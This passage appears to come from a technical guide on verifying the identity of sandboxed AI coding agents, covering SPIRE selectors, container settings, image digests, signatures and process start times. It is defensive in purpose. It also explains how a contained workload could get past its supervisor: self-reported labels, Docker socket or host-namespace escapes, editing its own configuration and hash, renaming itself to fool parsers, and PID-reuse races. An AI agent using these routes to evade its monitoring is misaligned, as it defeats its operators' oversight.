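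The certificate only authenticates the workload; Vega notes that authorisation is outside the scope of both projects. A git proxy that receives the certificate can verify that the requester matched a particular registration entry, but it needs its own policy to decide whether that requester may push to a branch. An intruder could steal the private key from the sandbox, so SPIRE issues short-lived certificates, which last one hour by default according to Vega.

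### What a rule can and cannot express

Let R be the set of selectors that an entry requires and O the set that the SPIRE agent observed. The SPIRE agent issues the identity if R ⊆ O, that is, if R is a subset of O. In Vega's example, a service receives the identity of a payments system only if it meets four conditions:

- Its node belongs to a certain security group at the cloud provider.
- Its pod is in the namespace `payments`.
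- Its pod uses the service account `pay-svc`.
- Its container started from an image with a specified ID.

Removing any condition can only let more workloads match. One of Unit 42's demonstration entries required only the namespace `default` and the service account `default`, which a pod typically gets if its deployer specifies neither. Such an entry could give many unrelated programs the same identity.

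Subset matching lets a rule require that a selector is present but not that it is absent, because if R ⊆ O, R is still a subset when the SPIRE agent observes additional selectors. Suppose an operator has approved a sandbox that runs images A and B. A rule that requires both would also match a sandbox running A, B and an unapproved image C. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the documentation of a system that runs workloads in virtual machines, describes this problem and Edera's solution, a selector for the number of images. A rule that also requires a count of 2 does not match the second sandbox, which has a count of 3. SPIRE's Kubernetes plugin has a similar selector for the number of images in a pod.

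A failed check can also look like missing data. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor*, the documentation for a commercial product that issues SPIFFE identities, describes an optional check of who signed an image. If the check fails, whether because the image is unsigned or because the network timed out, the product still attests the workload but omits the signature attributes. No attribute marks a signature as invalid, so a policy written to reject invalid signatures would never reject anything. The operator has to require an approved signer's name instead.

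### Who chose each value

The supervisor can read every field in a container's metadata from outside the sandbox, but some fields still depend on the workload, as Docker's health status showed. The table sorts common fields by who or what sets them.

| Author | Fields | What the field shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | PID on the host, user and group IDs, cgroup | Which process made the request, and which container it belongs to |
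| Container runtime | Container ID, image digest, mounts, privileges | What the runtime did when it started the container |
| Deployer | Namespace, service account, pod labels, annotations | What someone with permission to start the container intended |
| Image author | Image labels, default command, default environment variables | What the builder wrote into the image |
| Workload | Process title, logs, exit code | What the workload chose to display or return |

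The fields a deployer sets are as trustworthy as the people and programs that can start containers. A pod label such as `approved: true` shows only that someone who could create or edit the pod wrote it. A namespace is better evidence because a Kubernetes administrator can restrict who may create pods in it. However, anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally choose among its service accounts, so also requiring a particular service account may not exclude any of them. Some AI agents start containers for subtasks. If the coding agent has permission to do this, it is the deployer of the new containers, and every label it puts on them is a self-report.

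Metadata fields set by the image author, such as labels, are self-reports written in advance, because whoever wrote the workload's software in the image could also have written them. A label adds no assurance if the supervisor has already approved the image's digest, and without that approval, an attacker can build a different image with the same label.

Docker merges the labels in an image with those the deployer sets at start-up and stores them in one list, so the two groups are hard to tell apart. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor* shows how to build a workload's identity from a container label that names an application. If the deployer forgets to set that label, the image's author can choose the identity. Docker merges environment variables in the same way. SPIRL's product ignores them by default because they often contain secrets, not because of the merging.

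The fields that a workload sets itself are the least reliable. A process can overwrite the command line that `ps` displays. The kernel's link to the executable file is more reliable, and SPIRL's *Linux Workload Attestor* can use it to report the program's path and hash. But many AI agents run in Python, and for these the path and hash identify the Python interpreter, not the script. Exit code 137 usually means that the kernel killed the process, but a program can also return 137 itself. Docker has a separate field that records whether the container ran out of memory, and the workload cannot set it by choosing an exit code.

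An operator can see what a rule really checks by crossing out every selector whose value the workload or the image author could have chosen. For example, a rule on a Docker host might require the label `role=pusher` and user ID 1000. The kernel records the user ID correctly, but an image can specify both its labels and the user it runs as. Unless the deployer overrides these settings, anyone who gets an image started on that host can satisfy the rule. Crossing out both selectors leaves none, so the rule relies entirely on the workload's own description of itself. Adding the digest of an approved image gives the rule a selector that the author of another image cannot reproduce.

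### Requests made on a workload's behalf

Sometimes a program other than the workload needs the workload's identity. The git proxy in the running example might request a certificate for the coding agent and keep it outside the sandbox. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes two interfaces for such cases, which differ in who produces the selectors.

With the Delegated Identity API, an authorised program can examine a workload and submit a list of selectors to the SPIRE agent. The agent returns the matching identities without further checks, so the program can impersonate any workload whose identity the agent can issue. Alternatively, the program can submit a PID and let the agent examine the workload, but the program must then make sure that the kernel does not reuse the PID for another process during the request.

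The newer Broker API, which is still experimental, accepts only a reference to the workload, such as a PID or the name of a Kubernetes object. The SPIRE agent derives the selectors from that reference. The SPIFFE standard for this interface requires servers to verify reference data independently before trusting it. A buggy proxy could still refer to the wrong container, but it could not supply a false image or namespace for it. The operator can also limit which kinds of reference each program may use.

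### Settings that weaken the sandbox

An approved image can run in a container that barely confines it. The coding agent's digest, namespace and service account stay the same even if the deployer gives its container access to the host's disk. The supervisor therefore needs to read the container's settings too. SPIRE's selectors are little help because the list that Unit 42 obtained for a pod covers its names, labels, owner and images, but not its privileges, mounts or shared namespaces. The supervisor can get these settings from the container runtime and should check them before considering any credential request.

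Privileged mode is the most serious of these settings. In Docker it gives the container every capability and access to the host's devices, and it removes the default filter on system calls. A supervisor should treat a workload in a privileged container as if it were running directly on the host.

Linux divides the powers of the root user into units called capabilities. A container runtime grants a small set by default, and the deployer can add more. One of them, CAP_SYS_PTRACE, lets a process inspect processes that run as other users. Its reach is limited in an ordinary container because the PID namespace hides processes outside the container. If the deployer also shares the host's PID namespace, a process with this capability may be able to inspect every process on the machine, including a supervisor with credentials in its memory. The supervisor therefore has to judge the settings together,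 since two that each look tolerable may be dangerous in combination.

Sharing other namespaces with the host also weakens isolation. A container in the host's network namespace uses the host's network interfaces, so firewall rules for the container's interface don't apply to it. It can also connect to services that listen only on the host's loopback address. If the coding agent is supposed to reach GitHub only through the proxy, this setting may let it bypass the proxy. A shared IPC namespace can expose memory that host programs use to exchange data.

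A host mount makes a directory on the host available inside the container, so the supervisor has to check which directory is mounted and whether the container can write to it. Mounting a working copy of one repository may be acceptable. Write access to the supervisor's configuration directory would let the coding agent change the rules the supervisor uses to judge it, and even read-only access would expose any keys stored there.

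The container runtime's socket needs a separate check, because developers sometimes mount it so that an agent can build and test containers. Any program that can send commands to Docker's socket can have the daemon start another container with any settings, including privileged mode, which in practice gives the program root access to the host. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because the restriction applies to the file and not to messages sent through it.

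An operator cannot ban all these settings, because the programs that observe workloads need some of them. A SPIFFE security policy for running the SPIRE agent on OpenShift, a Kubernetes distribution, allows use of the host's PID, IPC and network namespaces and mounts of host directories, but not privileged containers. SPIRL's Docker attestor needs access to the runtime socket. The operator can keep a short list of the components that may have such settings, and the supervisor can refuse credentials to any other container that has them. Preventing such a container from starting is safer still. OpenShift can do this because it assigns a security policy to every pod it admits. Unit 42 recommends prohibiting privileged containers and access to the host.

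### When someone else controls the node

Identifying a workload from the host works only if the kernel, the container runtime and the kubelet return correct information. In 2026 Unit 42 showed that an attacker with root access to a node can obtain the identities of the workloads on it. Every identity system that relies on the node has this weakness, and Unit 42 advises operators to assume that when a node is compromised, so are all the identities assigned to it.

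The operator can limit how many identities the attacker can obtain, because the SPIRE server sends each SPIRE agent only the registration entries authorised for its node. If the entry for the payments service covers every node in the cluster, the service's identity is available on the node that runs the coding agent, even if no payments container has ever run there. Vega's example avoids this because its first condition restricts the identity to nodes in one security group. An operator who runs AI agents on untrusted code could give them their own nodes and register no other identities there.

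### Identifying a virtual machine

A SPIRE agent on the host cannot inspect processes inside a virtual machine. Edera runs each sandbox, or zone, as a virtual machine, so it places a SPIRE agent inside every zone that needs identities. The SPIRE server then has to decide whether to trust this inner agent, whose description of its own zone would be a self-report.

Edera solves this with a plugin that queries its daemon on the host. The daemon launched the zone, so it can confirm the launch without querying anything inside the zone. According to Edera, the zone cannot imitate the channel that carries the daemon's response. The response includes digests of the zone's kernel and its initrd, the small file system that the kernel uses while booting. A registration entry can therefore require an exact boot image.

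The daemon's answer covers only the launch, not what happens in the zone afterwards. Edera has selectors for individual workloads as well as whole zones, but the SPIRE agent and the workloads share the zone's kernel. A coding agent that took over this kernel could probably obtain any identity available in the zone, just as root access to a node exposes the identities there. An operator who wants to keep two workloads' identities apart should run the workloads in separate zones. An attacker with root in one zone would then have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the daemon or the neighbouring zones.

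Edera's documentation describes the feature as alpha, and it is off by default. Even in a zone with a SPIRE agent, a workload receives an identity only if the operator requests one when launching it. The operator can have the certificate and key mounted as read-only files, which suits programs without SPIFFE support, or can give the workload access to the SPIRE agent's socket.

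## Image digests: what a hash of the software shows

An image digest relies on SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same one. A single image digest can cover thousands of files because it is computed by hashing lists of hashes.

### Building the digest

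The Open Container Initiative, or OCI, publishes the standard format for container images. An image in this format is a set of files that refer to one another by hash. Writing H for SHA-256, a build tool produces them as follows:

1. It packs each set of file changes into an archive called a layer, L₁ to Lₙ, and computes the hash of each, dᵢ = H(Lᵢ).
2. It writes a configuration file C, which contains the default command, environment variables, user and labels, together with d₁ to dₙ. The configuration digest is H(C).
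3. It compresses each layer into a file Zᵢ for storage and computes zᵢ = H(Zᵢ).
4. It writes a manifest M, which lists H(C) and z₁ to zₙ. The manifest digest is H(M).
5. If the image exists for several types of processor, it writes an index I, which lists one manifest digest for each. The index digest is H(I).

If someone changes one line of the coding agent's program in layer L₃, d₃ changes. This changes the configuration file, which in turn changes the manifest and its digest. A host that knows the right manifest digest can therefore download the image from a registry (a server that stores images) without trusting the registry. The host hashes the manifest and compares the result with the digest it knows, then hashes each file the manifest lists and compares the result with that file's digest in the manifest.

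The same software can have several digests. Compressing the layers with different settings changes every zᵢ and the manifest digest, but not the configuration digest. Rebuilding an image from the same source code often changes all of these digests, because the archives record when each file was written. A mismatch therefore shows that the bytes differ, but the cause may be harmless.

### Which digest a tool reports

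Container tools use "image ID" for more than one of these values. In Docker's older image store, the image ID is the configuration digest. In the image store of containerd, the runtime underneath Docker, it is the digest of the index or manifest. Docker Engine 29, released in November 2025, made the containerd store the default for new installations, but upgraded hosts keep the older store, so two hosts can show different IDs for the same image.

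| Value | Hash of | Where an operator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration digest | Start-up settings and uncompressed layers | Image ID in Docker's older store and in containerd's interface for Kubernetes |
| Manifest digest | Configuration digest and compressed layers | After the @ sign in an image name, for an image built for one platform |
| Index digest | Manifest digests for several platforms | After the @ sign for a multi-platform image, and as the image ID in Docker's newer store |

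OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring data, describes the manifest digest as the digest by which a container image is known. If an operator records a manifest digest as the reference value but the host's runtime reports configuration digests, the supervisor will refuse the approved image. This error is harmless unless the operator responds by loosening the rule.

SPIRE's Docker plugin had a more dangerous source of confusion in a selector named `image_id`. *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*, Souto's proposed correction to the plugin's documentation, reported that in SPIRE 1.9.1 this selector contained the image's name and tag. Docker listed the ID of a test image as `644f45f6626c`, but the selector that matched was `envoyproxy/envoy:contrib-v1.29.1`. A maintainer first replied that the selector should contain a shortened hash of the configuration, then reproduced the result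 and opened an issue about the misleading name. An operator who trusted the selector's name would have believed that a rule required exact image contents when it required only a label.

### The same tag with new contents

A tag such as `stable` or `v1.29.1` is a pointer that the registry stores, and anyone who can write to the repository can usually move it. Suppose the operator tests `coding-agent:stable` on Monday, when the tag points to a manifest whose digest begins `9a41`. On Tuesday an attacker with a stolen registry password uploads an altered image, whose manifest digest begins `c7e0`, and moves the tag to it. On Wednesday the build server downloads `coding-agent:stable` and starts a container from it. The agent inside then requests its push credential.

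A supervisor that checks the tag finds `coding-agent:stable` in the container's metadata and grants the credential to the altered agent, while one that checks the digest refuses because `c7e0` does not match the approved `9a41…`. The operator can also keep the altered agent from starting by telling the runtime to launch the image by its full digest, `coding-agent@sha256:9a41…`. The runtime then rejects anything from the registry other than the approved contents.

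| Situation | Rule on the tag | Rule on the digest |
|---|---|---|
| The host downloads the altered image | Grants | Refuses |
| The host still has Monday's image and starts that | Grants | Grants |
| The developers publish a security fix under the same tag | Grants without review | Refuses until the operator approves the new digest |
| Someone copies the approved image to another name | Refuses | Grants |

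The supervisor must take the digest from the runtime's record of the container. The registry returns the tag's current digest, which doesn't show which image an earlier container started from. On Wednesday the registry would return `c7e0` even if the container were still running Monday's image. SPIRL warns in its Docker documentation that the recorded tag can later point to a different image, and recommends the configuration digest for policies that need a fixed image.

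Digest rules take more work to maintain because every update needs a new approval. An operator who approves a digest and forgets about it will keep running software with known flaws.

### What signatures and build provenance add

A digest identifies an image's contents but not its maker. A signature can tie the digest to the person or build system that made the image, so the operator can approve a maker in advance instead of approving every release.

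Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains how Sigstore lets build jobs sign software without long-lived keys. A build job on GitHub obtains a token that proves which repository and workflow the job belongs to. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate valid for a few minutes. The job signs its product, a public log records the signature, and the job discards the private key so that an attacker cannot steal it later. The job can also attach build provenance, a signed statement of the source repository, commit and workflow that produced the result.

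SPIRL's product can check both for a container image. By default, it accepts an image as verified only if an allowed identity signed the image and its provenance. The attacker with the stolen registry password could not produce either signature, so this check would have caught the altered agent even if the rule matched only the tag. The protection depends on how precisely the operator lists the allowed identities. An operator who allows every identity from GitHub accepts images signed by any workflow in any organisation. SPIRL caches successful results for five minutes, so an image may still pass for that long after the operator removes its signer. It skips the check for images built locally and never uploaded, because they have no registry digest.

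None of this shows that the software is safe. If a reviewer merges a harmful commit, the build workflow will still sign the resulting image, with accurate provenance. A rule that trusts a signer is also broader than one that trusts a digest, because it accepts everything the signer has ever signed, including old releases with known vulnerabilities. SPIRL suggests using the log's timestamp to reject images signed before a chosen date.

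Red Hat signs agent cards, the documents agents use to describe their identity and skills to other agents. It acknowledges that provenance cannot show whether an agent has the skills it claims. Its system accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even when the operator has turned enforcement on, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore avoid this check by omitting the signature, though a separate check of the workload's runtime identity would still apply.

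### Testing NVIDIA's claim about NemoClaw

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's software for setting up agents such as OpenClaw in OpenShell sandboxes. NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent hasn't* (2026) describes NemoClaw's digest checks as "making silent image replacement impossible". The image's digest is in `blueprint.yaml`, and an automated test rejects any proposed change that would replace it with a movable tag. NemoClaw also checks the digest of the blueprint itself at every launch. The blueprint contains the sandbox policy, the set-up code and the version limits, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent stack uses supply chain verified blueprint*.

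Naming an image by its digest prevents an attacker who controls only the registry from substituting a different image. Moving a tag does not affect a launch that names a digest, and altered layers fail the hash comparison when the host downloads them. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* claims only that a registry compromise or an accidental overwrite cannot silently swap the image.

The broader claim fails in at least three cases. An attacker who controls the release process can publish a blueprint with the digest of a harmful image and update the expected blueprint digest to match, just as an honest release does. The automated test would not catch this, because it looks for movable tags and cannot tell whether a digest belongs to a harmful image. The scheme does not cover a user who builds a custom image with the `--from` option, as the same guide states. An attacker with root access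 to the host can change the image's files after the runtime unpacks them, and container runtimes normally do not hash the unpacked files again at each start.

NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening* describes a stricter procedure for standard installations. NemoClaw selects an exact digest and checks the complete set of images published for its supported agents before it creates a sandbox. If it cannot reach the registry, or the set is incomplete or inconsistent, it stops rather than building an image locally. A local fallback would let anyone able to block the registry bypass the pinned digest.

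### What the image digest leaves out

Even a correct digest covers only the files and default settings that the runtime started from. The coding agent's container can differ from its approved image in several ways while the digest stays the same:

- **Files written after the start.** The runtime places a writable layer over the image, and the agent can save programs, plugins or shell settings there.
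- **Mounted volumes.** A directory mounted at `/app` hides the image's own files at that path, so the digest then describes code that the container never runs.
- **Environment variables.** The deployer can override the image's defaults, for instance to send the agent's requests to a different model server or to make its interpreter load extra code.
- **The command.** The deployer can replace the default program with any other in the image, such as a shell that downloads and runs a script.
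- **Downloaded packages.** NemoClaw has optional network settings that let an agent install software from the npm and PyPI package collections, and NVIDIA warns that these packages may contain malicious code.

The deployer fixes the mounts, variables and command at launch, so the supervisor can combine them with the image digest in one launch record and compare the record's hash with an approved value. The supervisor has to put the record in a standard form before hashing it, because the same settings in a different order would give a different hash. It should also leave out secrets that change between launches. Mounting the image's files read-only prevents the agent from altering them, but most agents need some writable space. Recording any code that the workload loads from that space is a task for runtime monitoring.

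A hash can fail to protect a file if the workload can change the hash too, as in NVIDIA's NemoClaw. By default, an OpenClaw agent can edit its own configuration file, and NVIDIA notes that the agent could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server this way. The image includes a SHA-256 hash of the file, but the sandbox user owns both, so the agent could change both. NVIDIA calls the hash "not a tamper-proof trust anchor" in this default setup, and NemoClaw does not enforce it at start-up. If the operator makes the hash read-only and owned by root, NemoClaw refuses to start when the file does not match.

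OpenShell also hashes programs while the sandbox runs. When a process opens a connection, OpenShell gets the path of its executable from the kernel and records the file's hash on first use. If someone later replaces the program, OpenShell denies its new connections. The check shows that the program has not changed since its first connection, but not that it was the right program to begin with. Showing that requires a reference value from outside the sandbox, or a guarantee that nobody could have written to the file earlier. NemoClaw provides this guarantee for programs in `/usr` by making the directory read-only.

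### Weights, prompts, guardrails and tools

The parts of an AI workload that most affect its behaviour are often outside the image. They include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (its standing instructions), the settings of its guardrails (filters on what goes in and comes out), and its tools. If the agent uses a hosted model, the weights are not on the operator's machines. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* lists the choice of model among the settings an operator can change while a sandbox runs. After such a change, the agent may behave quite differently under the same image digest.

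The framework by Spina and colleagues, which the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, published as a draft in May 2026, has a chapter on these parts. Two vendors, Fr0ntierX and Invary, helped to write it. The draft treats most of the parts as extensions of its image layer, each with its own reference value:

| Part | Proposed evidence | What the evidence does not cover |
|---|---|---|
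| Weights | Authenticated encryption, plus a signature over a list of the weights, the tokenizer and the configuration | Harmful behaviour that the model learned in training |
| System prompt and guardrails | Hash of each settings file when the workload loads it | Guardrails written into the program, which have no hash of their own and fall under the image digest |
| Reference documents | Signed list of permitted databases and hashes of document collections | New entries in a permitted database |
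| Program code | Image digest, and a log of the files loaded at boot | Scripts that Python or Node.js fetches or generates later |

The draft also specifies that the platform's vendor supplies the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and that a customer cannot override them. Someone with a stolen customer account could therefore approve a different agent image, but not a modified kernel that hides what the agent does.

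Weight files can exceed 100 GB, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at every start too slow. At an assumed 2 GB per second, one pass over 100 GB takes 50 seconds. They propose authenticated encryption instead, which produces a short tag along with the encrypted data. A key service releases the decryption key only after its own checks. The workload then recomputes the tag as it decrypts the weights, without a separate pass, and decryption fails if anyone has altered the data.

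The draft claims that this gives integrity assurance equivalent to hashing, which is true only against attackers without the key. A valid tag shows that someone with the key encrypted the data, so anyone who obtains the key, including a compromised workload, can encrypt altered weights that pass the check. An older version of the weights encrypted under the same key would also pass unless the scheme authenticates a version number. AES-GCM, a common method, can encrypt at most about 64 GB in one operation, so larger files must be split, and the scheme must also authenticate the order and number of the pieces. The draft recommends recording the digest as evidence, and comparing it with a reference value would detect both altered and outdated weights.

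Authenticated encryption makes most sense on a host that the operator does not trust. On a trusted host, the supervisor can hash the weights once when they arrive, store them where no workload can write, and mount them read-only in each sandbox.

The system prompt is harder to identify by hash, because many agents assemble it for each session from a template, the date, descriptions of the available tools and instructions found in the repository. The assembled prompt's hash can change between sessions even when the template's hash stays the same. The image digest covers tools inside the image, but if a tool runs on another company's server, its owner can change it without changing anything the supervisor can hash.

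Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested checks on an agent's model, tools and system prompt. They simulated eight organisations whose agents send one another requests, and ran each attack on five models with five wordings and three repetitions. Before calling an agent's model, their monitor compares the running model with the approved one, a web-search tool with its approved version, and a hash of the system prompt with the approved hash. These checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for model swaps, from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts, and from 81% to 100% for a poisoned tool. In the model swaps, the replacement did the job, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the change.

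These figures show that the comparisons work when the monitor receives true values, which the simulation guaranteed. Only the prompt is hashed, and the monitor recognises the tool by its module and function name, so an attacker who changed the function's code but kept its name would probably pass. The monitor runs the check only when a request enters the federation, not when the request later reaches other agents. Nguyen and Husain did not measure program files, container images or the host. Their monitor runs in the same process as the agent, and they acknowledge that it cannot guarantee integrity if an attacker controls the host.

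They have also released a package in which the calling agent's host signs a report of the model, tools and prompt for the receiving organisation, but their results come from the simulation, not the package. The package would not detect a false report from a compromised host. For a hosted model, even an uncompromised host would have to pass on the provider's own report of which model answered.

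## Process start times: telling one running instance from another

Any number of containers can share an image digest, so the supervisor also needs to recognise the instance it approved. Suppose it approves the coding agent at 10:00 and records that the agent is process 48213 on the host. A push request from process 48213 at 13:00 may come from a different program, because Linux reuses process numbers.

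### How soon a number comes round again

Linux normally gives each new process the next free number. When it reaches an upper limit, it returns to the low numbers and reuses those whose owners have exited. A comment in the source code of Git, the version-control program, puts the default limit at 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Administrators can raise it, and Boccassi (2024), in *PID FDs*, gives the maximum as 2²², or 4,194,304. On a host that starts 500 processes a second, the numbers come round again after

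32,768 / 500 ≈ 66 seconds, or

4,194,304 / 500 ≈ 8,389 seconds, which is about 2 hours 20 minutes.

An attacker can shorten the wait because, as Boccassi points out, starting a process requires no privileges. A workload could start and end thousands of processes until the process ID counter approaches the number it wants. A cgroup limit on processes only slows this down, because it caps how many exist at once, not how many are started in total.

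Inside a container, a PID can recur immediately, however high the PID limit, because each new PID namespace starts counting at 1. This caused a fault in claude-mem, a memory add-on for Claude Code. Its background worker saved its PID in a directory mounted from the host. After an operator stopped and restarted the container, the new worker often received the same PID as the old one, such as 11. The new worker checked whether process 11 was alive, detected its own process, and exited as if another worker were already running.

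### Reading the start time

Two processes in the same namespace cannot have the same process ID (PID) at the same time, so start times can distinguish processes that use the same PID at different times. The kernel reports a process's start time in field 22 of `/proc/PID/stat`. The Linux manual page *proc_pid_stat(5)* defines the value as clock ticks since the system booted. The call `sysconf(_SC_CLK_TCK)` returns the number of ticks per second, which is usually 100.

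A comment in Debian's *proc.go*, a source file from the container runtime runc, contains a sample line with 2971844 in field 22. If the supervisor found this value for the coding agent, it would calculate

2,971,844 / 100 = 29,718.44 seconds = 8 hours 15 minutes 18.44 seconds after boot.

If the host booted at 01:30:00, the agent started at 09:45:18.44. The supervisor can work out the boot time by subtracting the system's uptime from the current time, the method in OSSO's *linux / process uptime / exact*.

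The clock time is useful in logs, but the supervisor should compare the raw ticks. Two programs that each estimate the boot time can calculate slightly different start times for the same process. *ProcessStartTimeHelper.cs*, a file in the .NET source code, describes this jitter and the tolerance older code needs because of it. Correcting the system clock can also shift the calculated time without changing the ticks.

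Field 22 records the start time in clock ticks, and at 100 ticks a second, all processes that start within the same 10 milliseconds can have the same value. In *pid start time and new display field in proc pid stat*, Navin P proposed adding a more precise field to the kernel because field 22 is rounded down and therefore not unique. However, two processes could be confused only if they also had the same process number. To reuse a number that quickly, the host would have to go through all 32,768 within 10 milliseconds, or more than three million processes a second.

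A badly written parser is a more realistic danger. Field 2 is the process's name in parentheses, and according to Git's comment, a process can put any bytes in its name, including spaces and closing parentheses. The name in runc's sample line, `gunicorn: maste`, contains one space, so a supervisor that split the line at every space would read field 21 instead of field 22. On current kernels field 21 is always 0, so every process with one space in its name would seem to have started at tick 0. If one such process reused another's number, it would pass the comparison. A workload could cause this deliberately by renaming itself. Git and runc avoid the problem by finding the last closing parenthesis and counting fields from there.

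### A composite identity

Start times count from boot, so after a reboot a different process may have the same number and the same start time. Linux also generates a random boot identifier each time it starts. Heddle, a command-line tool for agents, records a PID together with this identifier, and a mismatch shows that the original process is gone. That pair alone would miss a number reused within one boot. A supervisor can cover both cases by recording four values:

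(boot identifier, container ID, PID on the host, start time in ticks)

The boot identifier, PID and start time together identify the process. The container ID connects the process to the image, mounts and settings that the supervisor has checked.

| Event | Boot identifier | Container ID | PID on the host | Start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker restarts the agent's crashed container | Same | Same | Usually different | Different |
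| The operator replaces the container with a new one | Same | Different | Usually different | Different |
| Another process receives the agent's old PID | Same | Same or different | Same | Different |
| The host reboots and Docker restarts the container | Different | Same | Same or different | Same or different |

The supervisor has to read all four values on the host. For a virtual machine, it can record the virtual machine monitor's process ID and start time. The guest's boot identifier is a poor substitute because whoever controls the guest kernel can change it, and two guests restored from the same snapshot start with the same one.

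### How SPIRE keeps track of a caller

Even when the kernel reports the correct process ID (PID) for a caller, a supervisor can misidentify that caller if the PID is reused before the supervisor looks up the process's other details. SPIRE gets a caller's PID from the kernel and then reads which container that PID belongs to. Suppose a hostile process connects to the SPIRE agent, leaves the open connection to a child process and exits. The kernel still reports the PID of the process that made the connection. If the kernel then assigns that PID to a payments program, the agent could read the payments program's container details and send that program's certificate to the hostile child.

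SPIRE's *Package peertracker*, the documentation of the component that prevents this, calls its method exit detection. On Linux it works as follows:

1. The workload connects, and the kernel reports the PID of the connecting process.
2. The SPIRE agent opens that process's entry in `/proc`, keeps it open and records the start time.
3. It reads the attributes it needs for selectors, such as the container ID.
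4. It calls a function named `IsAlive()`, which checks that the original process still exists and that the start time has not changed. If either check fails, the SPIRE agent refuses the request.

The last check has to come after the attributes are read. If the same process held the PID at steps 2 and 4, it also held it at step 3, so the attributes belong to it. If the only check came before step 3, the process could exit and another could take its PID before the attributes were read. The documentation therefore tells developers to call `IsAlive()` after using the PID to look anything up.

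A short gap remains between steps 1 and 2. If the caller exits during that gap and another process is assigned its process ID, the SPIRE agent will track the wrong process from the start, and its later checks will all succeed. To exploit the gap, an attacker has to make the ID come up for reuse just as the other program starts.

### Process file descriptors

Linux kernels since version 5.3 can close this gap with a process file descriptor, or pidfd, a handle that refers to one process instead of to a number. According to Boccassi, a pidfd stays valid only until the system has cleaned up after the process exits, and it never refers to another process.

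A program that opens a pidfd from a process number can still get the wrong process if the number has already been reassigned to another one. Linux 6.5 solved this with a socket option, SO_PEERPIDFD, which gives a server a pidfd for the process at the other end of a connection. Boccassi added support for it to D-Bus, a message system Linux services use to communicate. D-Bus passes on a pidfd only if it came from this option, so the recipient can rely on it.

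In 2024, a supervisor with a pidfd still had to convert it to a PID to find the process's user or cgroup. Boccassi described the safe procedure as converting the pidfd, reading `/proc`, then converting the pidfd again to check that nothing had changed. SPIRE does something similar. Linux 6.13 later let supervisors query these details directly through the pidfd.

A supervisor loses its pidfds when it restarts, but it can save a process's start time to disk. Podman, a container engine similar to Docker, combines the two methods in *pidhandle_linux.go*. It converts the pidfd to a string that it can store and later use to reopen a handle to the same process. If the kernel does not support this, Podman uses the start time instead. According to a comment in the file, the process may still exit before Podman creates the handle.

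A supervisor that mistakes one process for another may also kill the wrong one. A user reported in Red Hat's issue tracker that Podman could do this after a PID had been reused. The user was running an old, modified version. They described the problem as uncommon but real in large clusters and suggested storing the start time with the PID. A supervisor can also use a pidfd to send the kill signal to the intended process.

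### The polkit and OpenClaw cases

Start-time checks have failed at least once against a deliberate attack. Polkit is a Linux service that decides whether a program may perform privileged actions, such as installing software. It can remember a permission for a short time after a user enters a password, and it used to identify the permitted program by its PID and start time. The flaw CVE-2019-6133 let an attacker bypass this check. Linux creates a process in several steps, and at that time it recorded the start time in an early one. An attacker could stall a new process after that step until the permitted program's PID became free, so that the new process had the same PID and start time that polkit had recorded.

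The kernel now records the start time at a later step. Boccassi cites the flaw as a reason to use pidfds, which polkit has used internally since version 124.

PID reuse caused a fault in OpenClaw, the agent software that NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs in sandboxes, even with no attacker involved. OpenClaw locks an agent's session file so that only one process writes to it, and the lock file records the PID of the process holding the lock. If a container crashed and another process received the same PID, OpenClaw detected that the PID was in use and treated the abandoned lock as valid. HirokiKobayashi-R's *fix(sessions): harden recycled PID lock recovery follow-up* added the process's start time, from field 22 of `/proc/<pid>/stat`, to the lock file. If the PID is in use but its start time differs from the recorded one, OpenClaw now takes over the lock immediately.

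The first version of this fix did not cover lock files from older releases, which have no start time. OpenClaw still treated such a lock as valid while its PID was alive and the lock was not too old, even though the PID could be that of the new process trying to get the lock. The commit history of OpenClaw (2026) shows a further change on 2 March, *sessions*, to reclaim such locks.

OpenClaw's handling of a missing start time is suitable for locks but not for credentials. With a lock, treating a dead process as still running blocks a session for a while, whereas treating a live process as dead may let two processes write to the same file. With a credential, treating a new process as the original may give the credential to the wrong process, so a supervisor should refuse when it cannot read the start time.

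An earlier fault in OpenClaw shows what can happen without an instance check. OSV's *CVE-2026-27486* (2026) describes a clean-up routine that searched the whole machine for processes whose command lines matched a pattern. It killed them without checking that they belonged to OpenClaw, so on a shared host it could end unrelated programs. Version 2026.2.14 fixed this.

### What can change while the start time stays the same

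A process that replaces its program through the `execve` system call keeps its PID and start time. Many containers start with a short script that prepares the environment and then uses `execve` to replace itself with the main program. The composite identity therefore shows that the process is the same, but the supervisor needs runtime monitoring to detect that the program has changed.

A container's start time is the start time of its first process, so it cannot be used to identify processes launched later. If the coding agent started at 09:45 and downloaded and ran a program at 11:20, the container's recorded start time is still 09:45. Even an ordinary push comes from a git client that the agent launched moments before. The supervisor therefore has to identify the calling process separately and confirm that it belongs to the approved container.

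One agent process may also work on several tasks in turn, and its start time does not change between them. If the operator wants a fresh approval for each task, the supervisor has to track the tasks itself or start a new container for each one.

### Why a restart must end the old approval

Suppose the coding agent edits its own start-up script at 10:03 and crashes at 10:05. Docker restarts the same container and keeps its writable layer, so the new process runs the edited script. Only the process ID and start time reveal the restart. If the supervisor carried over its 10:00 approval, it would be trusting code it had never checked.

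Under MITRE's draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* (Spina and colleagues, 2026), a reboot or crash recovery begins a new attestation session. The validator, the framework's term for the relying party, must discard the old session's trust state and require a complete new round of attestation. MITRE accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026, so the wording may change.

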